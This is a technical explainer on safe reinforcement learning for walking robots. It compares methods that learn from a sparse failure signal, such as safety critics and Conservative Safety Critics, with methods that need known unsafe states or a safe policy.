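# Safe reinforcement learning from a sparse failure signal, compared with methods that need known unsafe states or a safe policy

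## Learning by trial and error when some errors are catastrophic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task by trying actions and observing how much reward follows. Nobody has to show the agent the correct behaviour, but it has to make mistakes to learn, and outside a simulator some mistakes wreck the machine. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep such mistakes rare. Its methods differ mainly in what the designer has to know before training begins. Some need a description of the unsafe states, some need a controller that is already safe, some need a place to practise where failure does little harm, and some need only a signal that arrives after a failure.

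### A robot learning to walk

*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk in a simulator. Fifty times a second, the learning program, or *agent*, reads the robot's *state*: the positions and velocities of its joints, its previous action, and the acceleration, rotation and tilt of its body. (Strictly, these readings are an *observation*, a partial view of the state, but the difference doesn't affect what follows.) The agent then chooses an *action*, here a target position for each of 12 leg joints. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its *policy*, usually a neural network. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer uses to specify the task. *STRIDE* rewards the robot for accelerating towards a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second and for holding that speed, and subtracts a penalty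 when it falls. Each attempt, called an *episode*, lasts at most 12 seconds, or 600 steps, and then the robot starts again.

An action can affect rewards long after the agent takes it, so the agent maximises the sum of future rewards rather than the next reward alone. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. Learning algorithms estimate these functions from experience and shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A robot that leans too far forward may still earn full reward at that instant, but the state's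 low value reflects the coming fall.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that a penalty in the reward does not prevent failures while the agent is learning, because the agent has to incur the penalty often enough for the low value to spread back to the states that precede a failure.

Training in *STRIDE* took about 440 falls. The robots needed some 13 minutes of experience before they could walk, and they fell roughly once every two seconds during that time. The finished policies completed every episode. These figures rest on two runs per robot. Across all the successful runs in the paper, including those of weaker versions of the method, 99 percent of the falls came before the robot could walk. Faster learning meant fewer falls. When the method ran without stiff joint control and mirrored copies of the training data, it learned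 more slowly and the average was over 2,000 falls.

Failures during training matter little in a simulator, but they matter on hardware, where some robots do learn. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, taught a real four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes on surfaces including grass and a hiking trail. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking, and falls could easily damage the motors. At 12 seconds per reset, 440 falls would add nearly an hour and a half to 13 minutes of practice, even if none of them broke the robot.

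A *catastrophic failure* here means an event, such as a fall that breaks the robot, that ends the episode and that the designer wants to be rare both during and after training.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

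A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost function C and a limit χ. The agent must find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t C(s_t)\Big] \le \chi,$$

where the expectation is an average over the episodes that π produces. The cost can stand for anything the designer wants to ration, such as battery charge or motor wear. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, chose the barest cost possible: C(s) is 1 if the agent has just failed and 0 otherwise. This is the *failure signal*, and it is sparse because it is almost always 0.

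With this cost the constraint takes on a simple meaning. Let N be the sum of the costs in one episode, that is, the number of failures. The first failure ends the episode, so N can only be 0 or 1, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = 0 \cdot P(N = 0) + 1 \cdot P(N = 1) = P(\text{failure}).$$

The expected cost of a policy is its probability of failure per episode, and χ becomes the *failure limit*, the highest probability of failure the designer accepts. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mostly used 0.03. A policy exactly at that limit would fail an average of 30 times in 1,000 episodes.

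The equality fails if either condition is not met. If the robot gets up after a fall and continues the episode, N can exceed 1, and its expectation is the average number of falls, which may be well above the probability of falling at all. Discounting the cost is worse, because a failure at step t then adds only γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a fall six seconds into a 12-second episode (step 300) adds about 0.05. A policy that falls then in 60 percent of its episodes would have an expected discounted cost just under 0.03 and would satisfy the constraint.

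A limit of exactly zero avoids the problem. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out failure whether or not the designer discounts. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) base their formulation in *SB-TRPO* on this fact. They argue that the positive limits in most earlier work suit a robot that has to save its battery, but not one that must never hit a person. Setting the limit to zero does not settle whether or when a learner can reach it.

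### Three goals that go by the name of safety

The definition of a CMDP does not specify whether the limit applies only to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries during training. Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "safe" for at least three different goals.

**Safety of the final policy.** Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, fold the constraint into the reward, so that the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ rises slowly while the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, and the policy adapts faster than λ does. One of their test cases is a simulated Mars rover on a grid, where hitting a rock ends the episode and shorter routes pass more rocks. The designer sets the acceptable probability of a crash, 1 percent in one experiment and 50 percent in another, and the rover looks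 for the quickest route within that limit. Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a policy within the limit, provided that any policy that breaks the limit can be made safer by a small change. The proof does not bound the number of crashes before convergence, and λ rises only when the policy exceeds the limit. They mention that combining their method with another might guarantee that the policy stays within the limit during training, but they leave this to future work.

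Wagner and colleagues explicitly stop at this goal. They assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, and they place safe exploration outside their scope. This is sensible when a good simulator is available, but it does not help with a surface like the soft mattress on which Ha and colleagues also trained their robot, because such materials are hard to simulate.

Ha and colleagues trained on the real robot, so they wanted fewer falls during training, from the start. They limited the tilt of its torso to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways, and enforced the limits with a multiplier of the same kind as λ. In a separate simulation test of the constraint, the robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best possible weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight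 takes repeated training runs, each with its own falls, which is impractical on a physical robot.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also aim to keep failures few, and they acknowledge that they cannot aim to avoid them entirely. An agent that has only the failure signal must fail a few times before it has anything to learn from.

**No failures during training.** Dalal and colleagues set out to keep the number of violations at zero throughout learning. They add a safety layer to the policy. For each proposed action, the layer predicts how a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall, will change, and it makes the smallest correction to the action that keeps the prediction within bounds. They tested it on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship must stay inside an enclosed region, with ten runs per task, and found no violations. (The counts that they plot come from evaluation episodes,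 though they state the result for training as a whole.)

Training without an observed failure does not guarantee that failures won't occur. *ROGER*, the method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), trained a real 60-kg quadruped to walk in five trials without a fall, which is impressive for a machine of that weight. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, five trials without a fall are compatible with a chance of falling of up to 45 percent per trial. A guarantee requires an argument that also covers trials that haven't been run.

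Many methods produce a safe policy by the end of training but do not ensure safety during training. In *Safe reinforcement learning using advantage-based intervention*, Wagener (2021) observed that much recent research produced a safe policy only after training, and called safety during training an open problem.

### What a method needs to know beforehand

An agent needs information from outside the training run to avoid failures it has not yet experienced. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* notes that the field's methods for keeping an agent safe while it learns rely on prior knowledge to steer it away from danger. This knowledge comes in several forms.

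| Prior information | What it would mean for a walking robot |
|---|---|
| A per-step cost | A number at every time step that shows how close the robot is to trouble, such as the tilt of its torso |
| Knowledge of unsafe states | A map, formula or test that identifies a state as a failure before the robot has ever been in it |
| A safe policy | A controller that already keeps the robot upright, at least from some starting positions |
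| Practice data or labels | Falls in a simulator or on an easier task, old recordings, or human judgements about which situations are dangerous |
| Only a failure signal | A 1 when the robot has just fallen and a 0 at all other times |

Real methods often draw on more than one row. Ha and colleagues use tilt limits as a per-step cost, but setting those limits required knowing that a robot's torso tilts before it falls. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues belongs in the bottom row, but for their walking experiment with the Laikago, a simulated quadruped, they started every method in the comparison from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

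Practice data is the loosest category. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) has the agent learn about safety in one set of tasks and use that knowledge to constrain its behaviour in later ones. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses previously collected data to learn where violations happen before the agent starts the task. With either method, some failures usually still have to occur, but they happen earlier or where they do less harm.

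### How the contrast entered the literature, and a misreading of it

Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced an algorithm that learns a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the probability of failure from a bare failure signal. They wrote that most earlier approaches require additional assumptions, such as a function the learner can query to check whether a state is safe, a default safe controller, knowledge of all the unsafe states, or "only obtaining safe policies after training converges, while being unsafe during the training process".

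The last item is an objection that loose grammar placed in a list of requirements. The objection is that some methods become safe only once training has converged, and that the agent goes on failing until then. The technology news site VentureBeat read the list literally. Its summary of the research names "safe policies obtained after training" among the things that other methods require, which makes it sound as if those methods need a finished safe policy as an input. Some methods do need a safe policy at the outset, and the default controller in the list of Bharadhwaj and colleagues refers to them. But no method can require in advance the policy that its own training is supposed to produce.

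Bharadhwaj and colleagues cite two papers for this objection. It is fair to Tessler and colleagues, whose proof concerns the policy at convergence, but not to Dalal and colleagues, whose stated goal was zero violations during learning and who reported meeting it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues repeat it against Dalal and colleagues in their survey of related work, writing that only the optimal policy learns to be safe in that method.

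A stronger objection to the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is that it needs more than a failure signal provides. It needs a continuous measurement at every step, whereas a failure signal is only 0 or 1. It also needs a predictive model before reinforcement learning starts. To train that model, Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and any of these episodes could end in a violation. They argue that in a real installation, such as the cooling system of a data centre, a violation would only mean crossing a cautious threshold, at which point a conservative backup controller takes over. That may well be true of a cooling system, but the designer must then also have a *fallback policy* that can be trusted to keep the system safe when the learner's actions look dangerous.

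## What a learner can infer from a failure signal alone

A failure signal arrives too late to prevent the failure that triggered it, but it can help prevent later ones if the learner infers which earlier states and actions led to that failure.

### From a signal to a probability

Write I(s) for the value of the failure signal in state s. The learner wants to know how likely the agent is to fail at some later point if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. If s is itself a failure, the answer is 1. Otherwise the agent moves to a state s′ and picks an action a′ there, and its chance of failing from s is the average of its chances from all the places it might go next. Srinivasan and colleagues write this as a recursion:

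$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the expectation averages over the next states that the environment produces and the next actions that π chooses. A learned version of this function is a *safety critic*. The recursion has the same form as the one for rewards, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can fit it. The factor 1 − I(s) switches off everything after a failure, so each failure counts once, and with γ = 1 the value of Q is the probability of ever failing. (At γ = 1 the recursion alone does not pin Q down. For an agent that circles forever among safe states, any constant satisfies it. Estimates that start at 0 still end up right, and any γ below 1 removes the ambiguity.)

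### Three states in a row

Suppose an agent can pass through three states, A, B and C. In each state, the agent advances with probability 0.5 under its policy and otherwise takes a safe exit, which ends the episode. Advancing from A leads to B, from B to C, and from C to failure. An agent in C therefore fails with probability 0.5. An agent in B reaches C half the time, so it fails with probability 0.25. An agent in A reaches B half the time, so it fails with probability 0.125.

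| State | Advances half the time, γ = 1 | Same, but never advances from C | Always advances | Advances half the time, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the policy stops advancing from C, all three values fall to 0, although the environment has not changed. Advancing from C is still fatal, so Q for that action is still 1. A failure probability is therefore determined by both the state and the policy, and the value at A can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on what the agent does later.

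A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a failure but no policy can avoid failure from there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. None of the three states in the example is irrecoverable, because each has an exit. C would be irrecoverable if it had no exit.

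Because the critic's values depend on the policy, it is hard to choose suitable training data. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random, and a critic trained on those episodes gives careful actions too high a value because reckless actions followed them. In the example, old episodes would give B a value of 0.25 even if the current policy always leaves at C. Srinivasan and colleagues also need unsafe actions in the data, since otherwise the critic has no failures to learn from. They compromise by training the critic on episodes in which it has already blocked the actions it rates as too risky.

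Discounting shrinks these estimates, as it shrinks the expected cost in a CMDP, so they depend on how soon a failure would come as well as how likely it is. With γ = 0.6, state A would pass a failure limit of 0.03, although the agent fails from there one time in eight. Srinivasan and colleagues include the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels, and the values used in practice can be very low. When Thomas and colleagues tuned several rival methods with safety critics on simulated robots, they chose discounts of 0.5 and 0.6. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, they used a discount of 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.3. An action that makes a fall certain two steps later then scores 0.36, above the threshold, while an action that makes a fall certain three steps later scores 0.216 and passes.

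*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state. Its discounted recursion also shrinks values, multiplying each success by γ^T, where T is the number of steps it took. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success, which becomes very loose on long tasks but is cautious. Discounting failures is more dangerous because it underestimates the probability of failure.

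The recursion also determines how quickly a failure changes the estimates for earlier states. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, each update replaces the old estimate outright, and the agent advances from A to B to C and then fails. A one-step update depends only on the next state. When the agent passes A and B on this run, the states after them still have values of 0, so only the estimate for advancing from C changes, rising to 1. The value of C is now 0.5. The next time the agent goes from B to C, the estimate for advancing from B rises to 0.5, and the estimate for advancing from A rises to 0.25 only on a later run. If a mistake came 100 steps before a fall, its estimate would take about 100 such rounds to change.

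The agent does not have to fail 100 times, however, because most of these algorithms store past transitions and reuse them, so repeated updates can propagate one recorded failure back through all the states that led to it. Learning is still slow, because an indicator gives no feedback until the event happens. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by using a function that can vary across the state space before the agent reaches the goal. A failure signal does not contain that information.

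### Endings, penalties and limits

A designer can use the failure signal to end the episode, subtract a penalty from the reward, or enforce a limit on the probability of failure.

The effect of ending the episode depends on the sign of the rewards. If a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step, an endless episode has a discounted return of 100 with γ = 0.99, and a robot that falls loses all later rewards. If the reward is instead −1 at every step until the robot reaches a goal, an endless episode has a return of −100, so a robot that cannot find the goal gets a higher return by falling immediately. Standard simulated walking tasks often include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from three of their four tasks because it builds the safety goal into the task reward.

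They also calculate how large an explicit penalty has to be, for environments without randomness. They treat a failure as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives −C at every step. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent in an irrecoverable state fails within H* steps. At best, then, a fatal action earns r_max for H* steps and −C for ever after. An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe from then on, and earns at least r_min at every step. The penalty is large enough if the fatal action comes out worse even so. With both totals multiplied by 1 − γ, the condition is

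$$\big(1-\gamma^{H^*}\big)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C < r_{\min}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, C must exceed 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure. That penalty rises to about 173 with H* = 100 and about 15,000 with H* = 500, because discounting shrinks its effect more when there is a longer delay between the action responsible and the failure.

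A learner with only the failure signal is not given H*, which depends on the robot's dynamics. The result also applies only to the best policy under the penalised reward, not to the policies the agent tries while learning.

Randomness causes a deeper problem when every action carries some risk. The penalty has to be large enough that an action just under the acceptable risk ranks above one just over it, however much more the riskier action earns. The required penalty grows without bound as the two risks get closer. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, in which p is the acceptable probability of failure and q is the minimum probability that an action over this limit leads to failure within H steps. Their formula for the penalty only works if qγ^H is greater than p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so the condition never holds when the discount factor γ is below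 1.

When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

With a limit on the failure probability, the designer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty for a failure should be. Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 110 per episode and fails in 10 percent of episodes, while a careful policy earns 100 and fails in 1 percent. With a penalty of 100 per failure, the fast policy scores higher, by 100 to 99, but with a penalty of 120 the careful policy does, by 98.8 to 98. To choose the right penalty, the designer would have to know in advance what both policies earn. A failure limit of 3 percent rules out the fast policy whatever it earns. However, the learner now has to estimate the failure probability of its current policy from a signal that is almost always 0.

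### Costs at every step: Constrained Policy Optimization

More frequent costs make this estimate easier. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), an algorithm that attaches a cost to every transition and limits the expected discounted sum of these costs. They wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not only the final one.

At each update, CPO collects episodes with the current policy and uses them to predict how a slightly different policy would change both reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost must not exceed the limit d, and the average KL divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, must not exceed δ. CPO has to keep the steps small because the data show only the states that the old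 policy visits, and a very different policy would visit others. The update is approximate, so Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here J_C is the expected discounted cost. ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

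This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, for example, the added term is 1,400 times ε_C. If the cost is a failure signal that ends the episode, its expected sum cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε_C passes about 0.0007. In the simulations, CPO did much better than the bound guarantees. It held the cost close to the limit in all the tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones. A rival method with a gradually adjusted multiplier overshot the limit in some tasks. In one, a four-legged robot trained with this method stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and the cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

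The same task shows how sensitive learning is to the size of a fixed penalty. The robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, but at 5 it kept costs low and never learned to earn any reward.

CPO can use a binary cost as well as one that varies continuously, such as the tilt angle of a robot's torso. Its definition allows the cost to be any number, and in the CPO paper's experiments the underlying cost was 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. This cost differs from a failure signal mainly in how often it arrives and whether it ends the episode. In one group of tasks, the agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay within a narrower region. The region has no physical walls, so a robot that strays outside can keep running and receives a cost of 1 at every step, while a robot that breaks on its first fall produces a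 single 1 and then no more data.

Even these costs were sparse enough that Achiam and colleagues smoothed them in most tasks. To each cost, they added a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. That model serves much the same purpose as a safety critic. Without this addition, CPO still came close to keeping costs within the limit. CPO could therefore use a failure signal in principle, but it would have far fewer nonzero costs to learn from.

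### Why no learner can guarantee zero failures

Suppose two environments are identical except for the result of one action in one state. In the first, the action opens a shortcut to a large reward. In the second, it destroys the agent. Until the agent tries the action, its observations are equally likely in both environments, so whatever algorithm it uses, it is equally likely to try the action in both. If it has a 20 percent chance of ever trying the action in the first environment, it has a 20 percent chance of destroying itself in the second. It can eliminate that risk only by never trying the action, which means it never finds the shortcut in the first environment.

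The argument applies to every untried action, including the first. An agent that knows nothing has no guarantee that even standing still is safe, because it has not yet seen what happens when it does so.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues go slightly further and call zero failures impossible. An agent could avoid failure by luck, but this is not guaranteed, and the agent would learn nothing about danger because it would see the same all-zero signal in an environment where it could not fail.

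The argument no longer holds if the agent can tell the two environments apart beforehand. Prior knowledge of the danger can make this possible, and so can a *regularity assumption*, such as that similar actions have similar effects. Without such help, the agent can find out which actions are fatal only by failing. Suppose three of ten unlabelled buttons are fatal and the agent does not know how many are. To find out which are safe, it has to press all ten and fail three times. It also has to be able to continue after each failure, which may not be possible if a failure breaks the robot.

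### Finding every unsafe action in finite time

Failures may be unavoidable, but they need not go on for ever. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, prove that a learner with only a binary damage signal can identify all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of trials. ("Almost sure" is the mathematical term for an event that has probability 1.)

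The simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The learner keeps pulling machines and drops each one the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe machine. A machine that causes damage with probability μ per pull lasts 1/μ pulls on average, or about 33 pulls if μ is 0.03. Each unsafe machine causes damage exactly once, so the number of damage events equals the number of unsafe machines.

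In a Markov decision process an action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. The algorithm for this case, the Barrier Learner, keeps a table B(s, a) with an entry for every pair of state and action. All entries start at 0, which means "not known to be unsafe". The learner then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a pair (s, a) at random from those whose entry is still 0.
2. Take action a in state s, and observe the next state s′ and the damage signal d.
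3. Replace B(s, a) with B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.

The logarithm is 0 when there is no damage and −∞ when there is. An entry therefore changes permanently to −∞ if damage occurs or if the action leads to a state where every action's entry is already −∞.

In the three-state example, the Barrier Learner marks only advancing from C as unsafe. It does not mark advancing from B, because an agent that reaches C can still take the exit. The safety critic gave advancing from B a value of 0.5 because it averages over what the policy would do in C, whereas the Barrier Learner uses the value of the best action available there. If C had no exit, the Barrier Learner would first mark C's only action. It would then mark advancing from B the next time it sampled that action.

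Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples until the table is correct:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on every transition probability that is not 0, and the lag L is the longest that damage can take to show up after an unsafe action. The theorem needs a finite set of states and actions. It also needs the freedom to start from any state and try any action there, which a simulator can offer but a real robot usually cannot.

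One argument is that sorting actions into safe and unsafe takes far fewer samples than finding the best action. To find a nearly optimal policy, a learner must estimate values precisely, and the number of samples it needs grows with 1/(1 − γ)³ and with the inverse square of the permitted error. But it can rule out an action that directly causes damage after seeing the damage once.

A finite bound can still be very large. In their simulation, a robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its position and heading into 3,528 states with 8 actions each, which makes 28,224 state-action pairs. The bound is then about 290,000 samples times (L + 1)/ρ, or roughly 17 million if L is 5 and ρ is 0.1. The algorithm can cause at most 28,224 crashes, since each pair can cause damage only once, but few robots would survive that many. A walking robot with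 12 leg joints, at ten positions per joint, has a trillion states, not counting velocities.

The simulated robot practised for two million episodes to learn the table. It then learned to drive to a goal using only actions that the table still allowed, and reached the goal in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner, penalised 100 for each crash, reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and the result was the same after 50,000. The table helped, but this comparison leaves out the crashes that happened while the robot was learning the table.

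The theorem's safety standard is also very strict. A pair counts as unsafe if damage has a nonzero probability whatever the agent does afterwards. On a physical robot with noisy motors, this may be true of every action, which would leave the learner with no permitted actions. For slot machines, Castellano and colleagues offer a relaxed version that accepts a damage probability up to some μ and drops a machine only after a statistical test. Suppose the learner has to detect machines that cause damage more than 3 percent of the time, while dropping those at or below 1 percent with a probability of at most 5 percent. By their formula, detecting one bad machine takes at most about 229 pulls on average. For Markov decision processes, they instead allow a fixed number of damage events per episode, which does not help if the first one ends the episode.

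Finally, a learner does not know when its table is complete. Castellano and colleagues give a sample size sufficient to complete the table with any desired probability, but computing it requires ρ and L, which the learner cannot infer from the damage signal. If the learner does not know how rare the rarest transition is, it cannot tell a safe action from one whose damage has not shown up yet.

### How much a run without failures proves

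The same uncertainty affects a designer who wants to check that a policy respects a failure limit. Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. The probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

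If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, a run of n episodes without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The 3/n approximation is poor for very small n. The 60-kg quadruped completed five trials without falling, for which the approximation gives an upper bound of 60 percent on the failure probability and the exact formula gives 45 percent.

| Failure limit | Episodes needed, all without failure | Time at 12 seconds per episode |
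|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 10 hours |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 100 hours |

These figures are best cases because they assume no failures and leave out the time for resets. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a designer who sees one fall needs 158 episodes instead of 100 to support a limit of 0.03. The episodes must also resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, since 30,000 episodes without a fall on a flat floor don't show how often it would fall on a staircase.

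A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes gives its safety critic one positive example per 10,000 episodes. As the policy becomes safer, the critic has fewer failures to learn from, and its estimate of the failure probability is hardest to check at the low probabilities that matter most.

The policy also changes during training, so the absence of failures under an earlier policy doesn't show that the current one is safe. A learner can't run 30,000 test episodes after every update. It can keep each update small, as CPO does, so that evidence about the old policy is still relevant to the new one. It can also overestimate the danger of actions it has little data on. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do both.

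## Conservative Safety Critics: the algorithm, its guarantee and its results

Bharadhwaj and colleagues call their algorithm *Conservative Safety Critics* (CSC). It learns from the task reward and the failure signal, and it uses a safety critic in two places: to screen each action before the agent takes it, and to make risky actions less attractive when the policy changes. Training runs in rounds, or *epochs*, with these steps:

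1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy. Before each action, the critic estimates the probability of a later failure, and the agent draws a different action if the estimate is above a threshold ε.
2. The agent stores every transition, with its reward and failure signal, in a *replay buffer*, and records the fraction of episodes that ended in failure.
3. The learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more reward, subject to a limit on predicted failures and a limit δ on how far the policy can move.
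4. It retrains the critic on the buffer, with an extra term that pushes the estimates up.
5. It adjusts λ, the price that the policy pays for predicted failures. The recorded failure rate sets ε for the next epoch.

### An estimate pushed towards danger

A critic trained on only a few examples of an action can badly misjudge its risk. If it overestimates the risk, the agent loses some reward. Underestimating the risk is worse because a policy trained to maximize reward will move towards dangerous actions that the critic rates as safe, which can destroy the agent.

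The same problem, with the sign reversed, arises in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The agent tends to choose actions whose rewards it overestimates, and it cannot correct those estimates by trying the actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that lowers the estimated value of actions the learned policy prefers and raises the estimated value of actions in the recordings.

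Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of that term, since a cautious estimate of danger is a high one. Their critic Q_C minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here D is the replay buffer, π is the current policy, and y is the target value that the failure-probability recursion gives for each stored transition. The last term alone would train an ordinary safety critic. The bracketed terms raise the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lower those for actions in the buffer, and α sets how strongly they do this.

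Suppose an agent can brake or swerve in some state, and the recursion gives both actions a failure probability of 0.1. In the buffer, the agent braked in this state 90 percent of the time and swerved 10 percent of the time. The current policy brakes 80 percent of the time and swerves 20 percent. If the critic can fit each action separately, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q_C(a) = y(a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right),$$

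where β(a) is the share of action a in the buffer. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the estimate for swerving rises to 0.6 and the estimate for braking falls to 0.044. Averaged over the current policy's choices, the estimate is 0.156, which is safely above 0.1. But the estimate for braking, the action the agent takes most often, is less than half of what it should be.

Kumar and colleagues, whose mathematics underlies CSC, prove that their bound on the estimate holds on average over the policy's actions, but warn that it can fail for individual actions, particularly common ones. They also analyse a simpler loss without the term for recorded actions. With a large enough α, that loss bounds the estimate for every action in the recorded states, but less tightly. CSC uses the version with the tighter bound, which is questionable for a safety critic because the agent uses the critic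 to judge one action at a time.

The average increase in the estimates depends on how much the policy differs from the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the gap in conservative Q-learning as the chi-squared divergence between the two, which is 0 when they agree exactly. In the braking example the divergence is 0.11, and the average estimate exceeds 0.1 by half of that, 0.056. The recursion reuses the raised estimates at each update, so the excess can build up over many steps.

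The limit δ on policy change therefore reduces the safety margin that the pessimistic critic adds. The margin shrinks as the policy gets closer to the recent data in the buffer, and a policy that changes slowly stays close to that data. Older data in the buffer keeps the margin from vanishing.

### Screening each action

The threshold for an action is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V_C\big),$$

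where V̂_C is the fraction of episodes that ended in failure in the last epoch. With γ = 0.99, a failure limit χ of 0.03 and no recent failures, ε is 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. The agent takes an action only if the critic puts the probability of a later failure at or below 3 in 10,000. Each recent failure tightens the threshold:

| Failures in the last 100 episodes | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
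| 1 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.0002 |

Once the failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, because a probability cannot be negative. In a small batch, a single failure is enough: if χ is 0.03, one failure in 33 episodes exceeds it. The algorithm also sets V̂_C to χ before training, so the threshold is exactly 0 in the first epoch.

The agent would then search forever for an action that passes the check, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues stop the search after 100 draws. If every draw fails, the agent has to take an action that the critic rejected, and the natural choice is the one with the lowest estimated chance of failure. The threshold then has no effect, and the critic can at best rank the sampled actions. This is normal early in training, when failures are frequent and the critic's ranking is least reliable.

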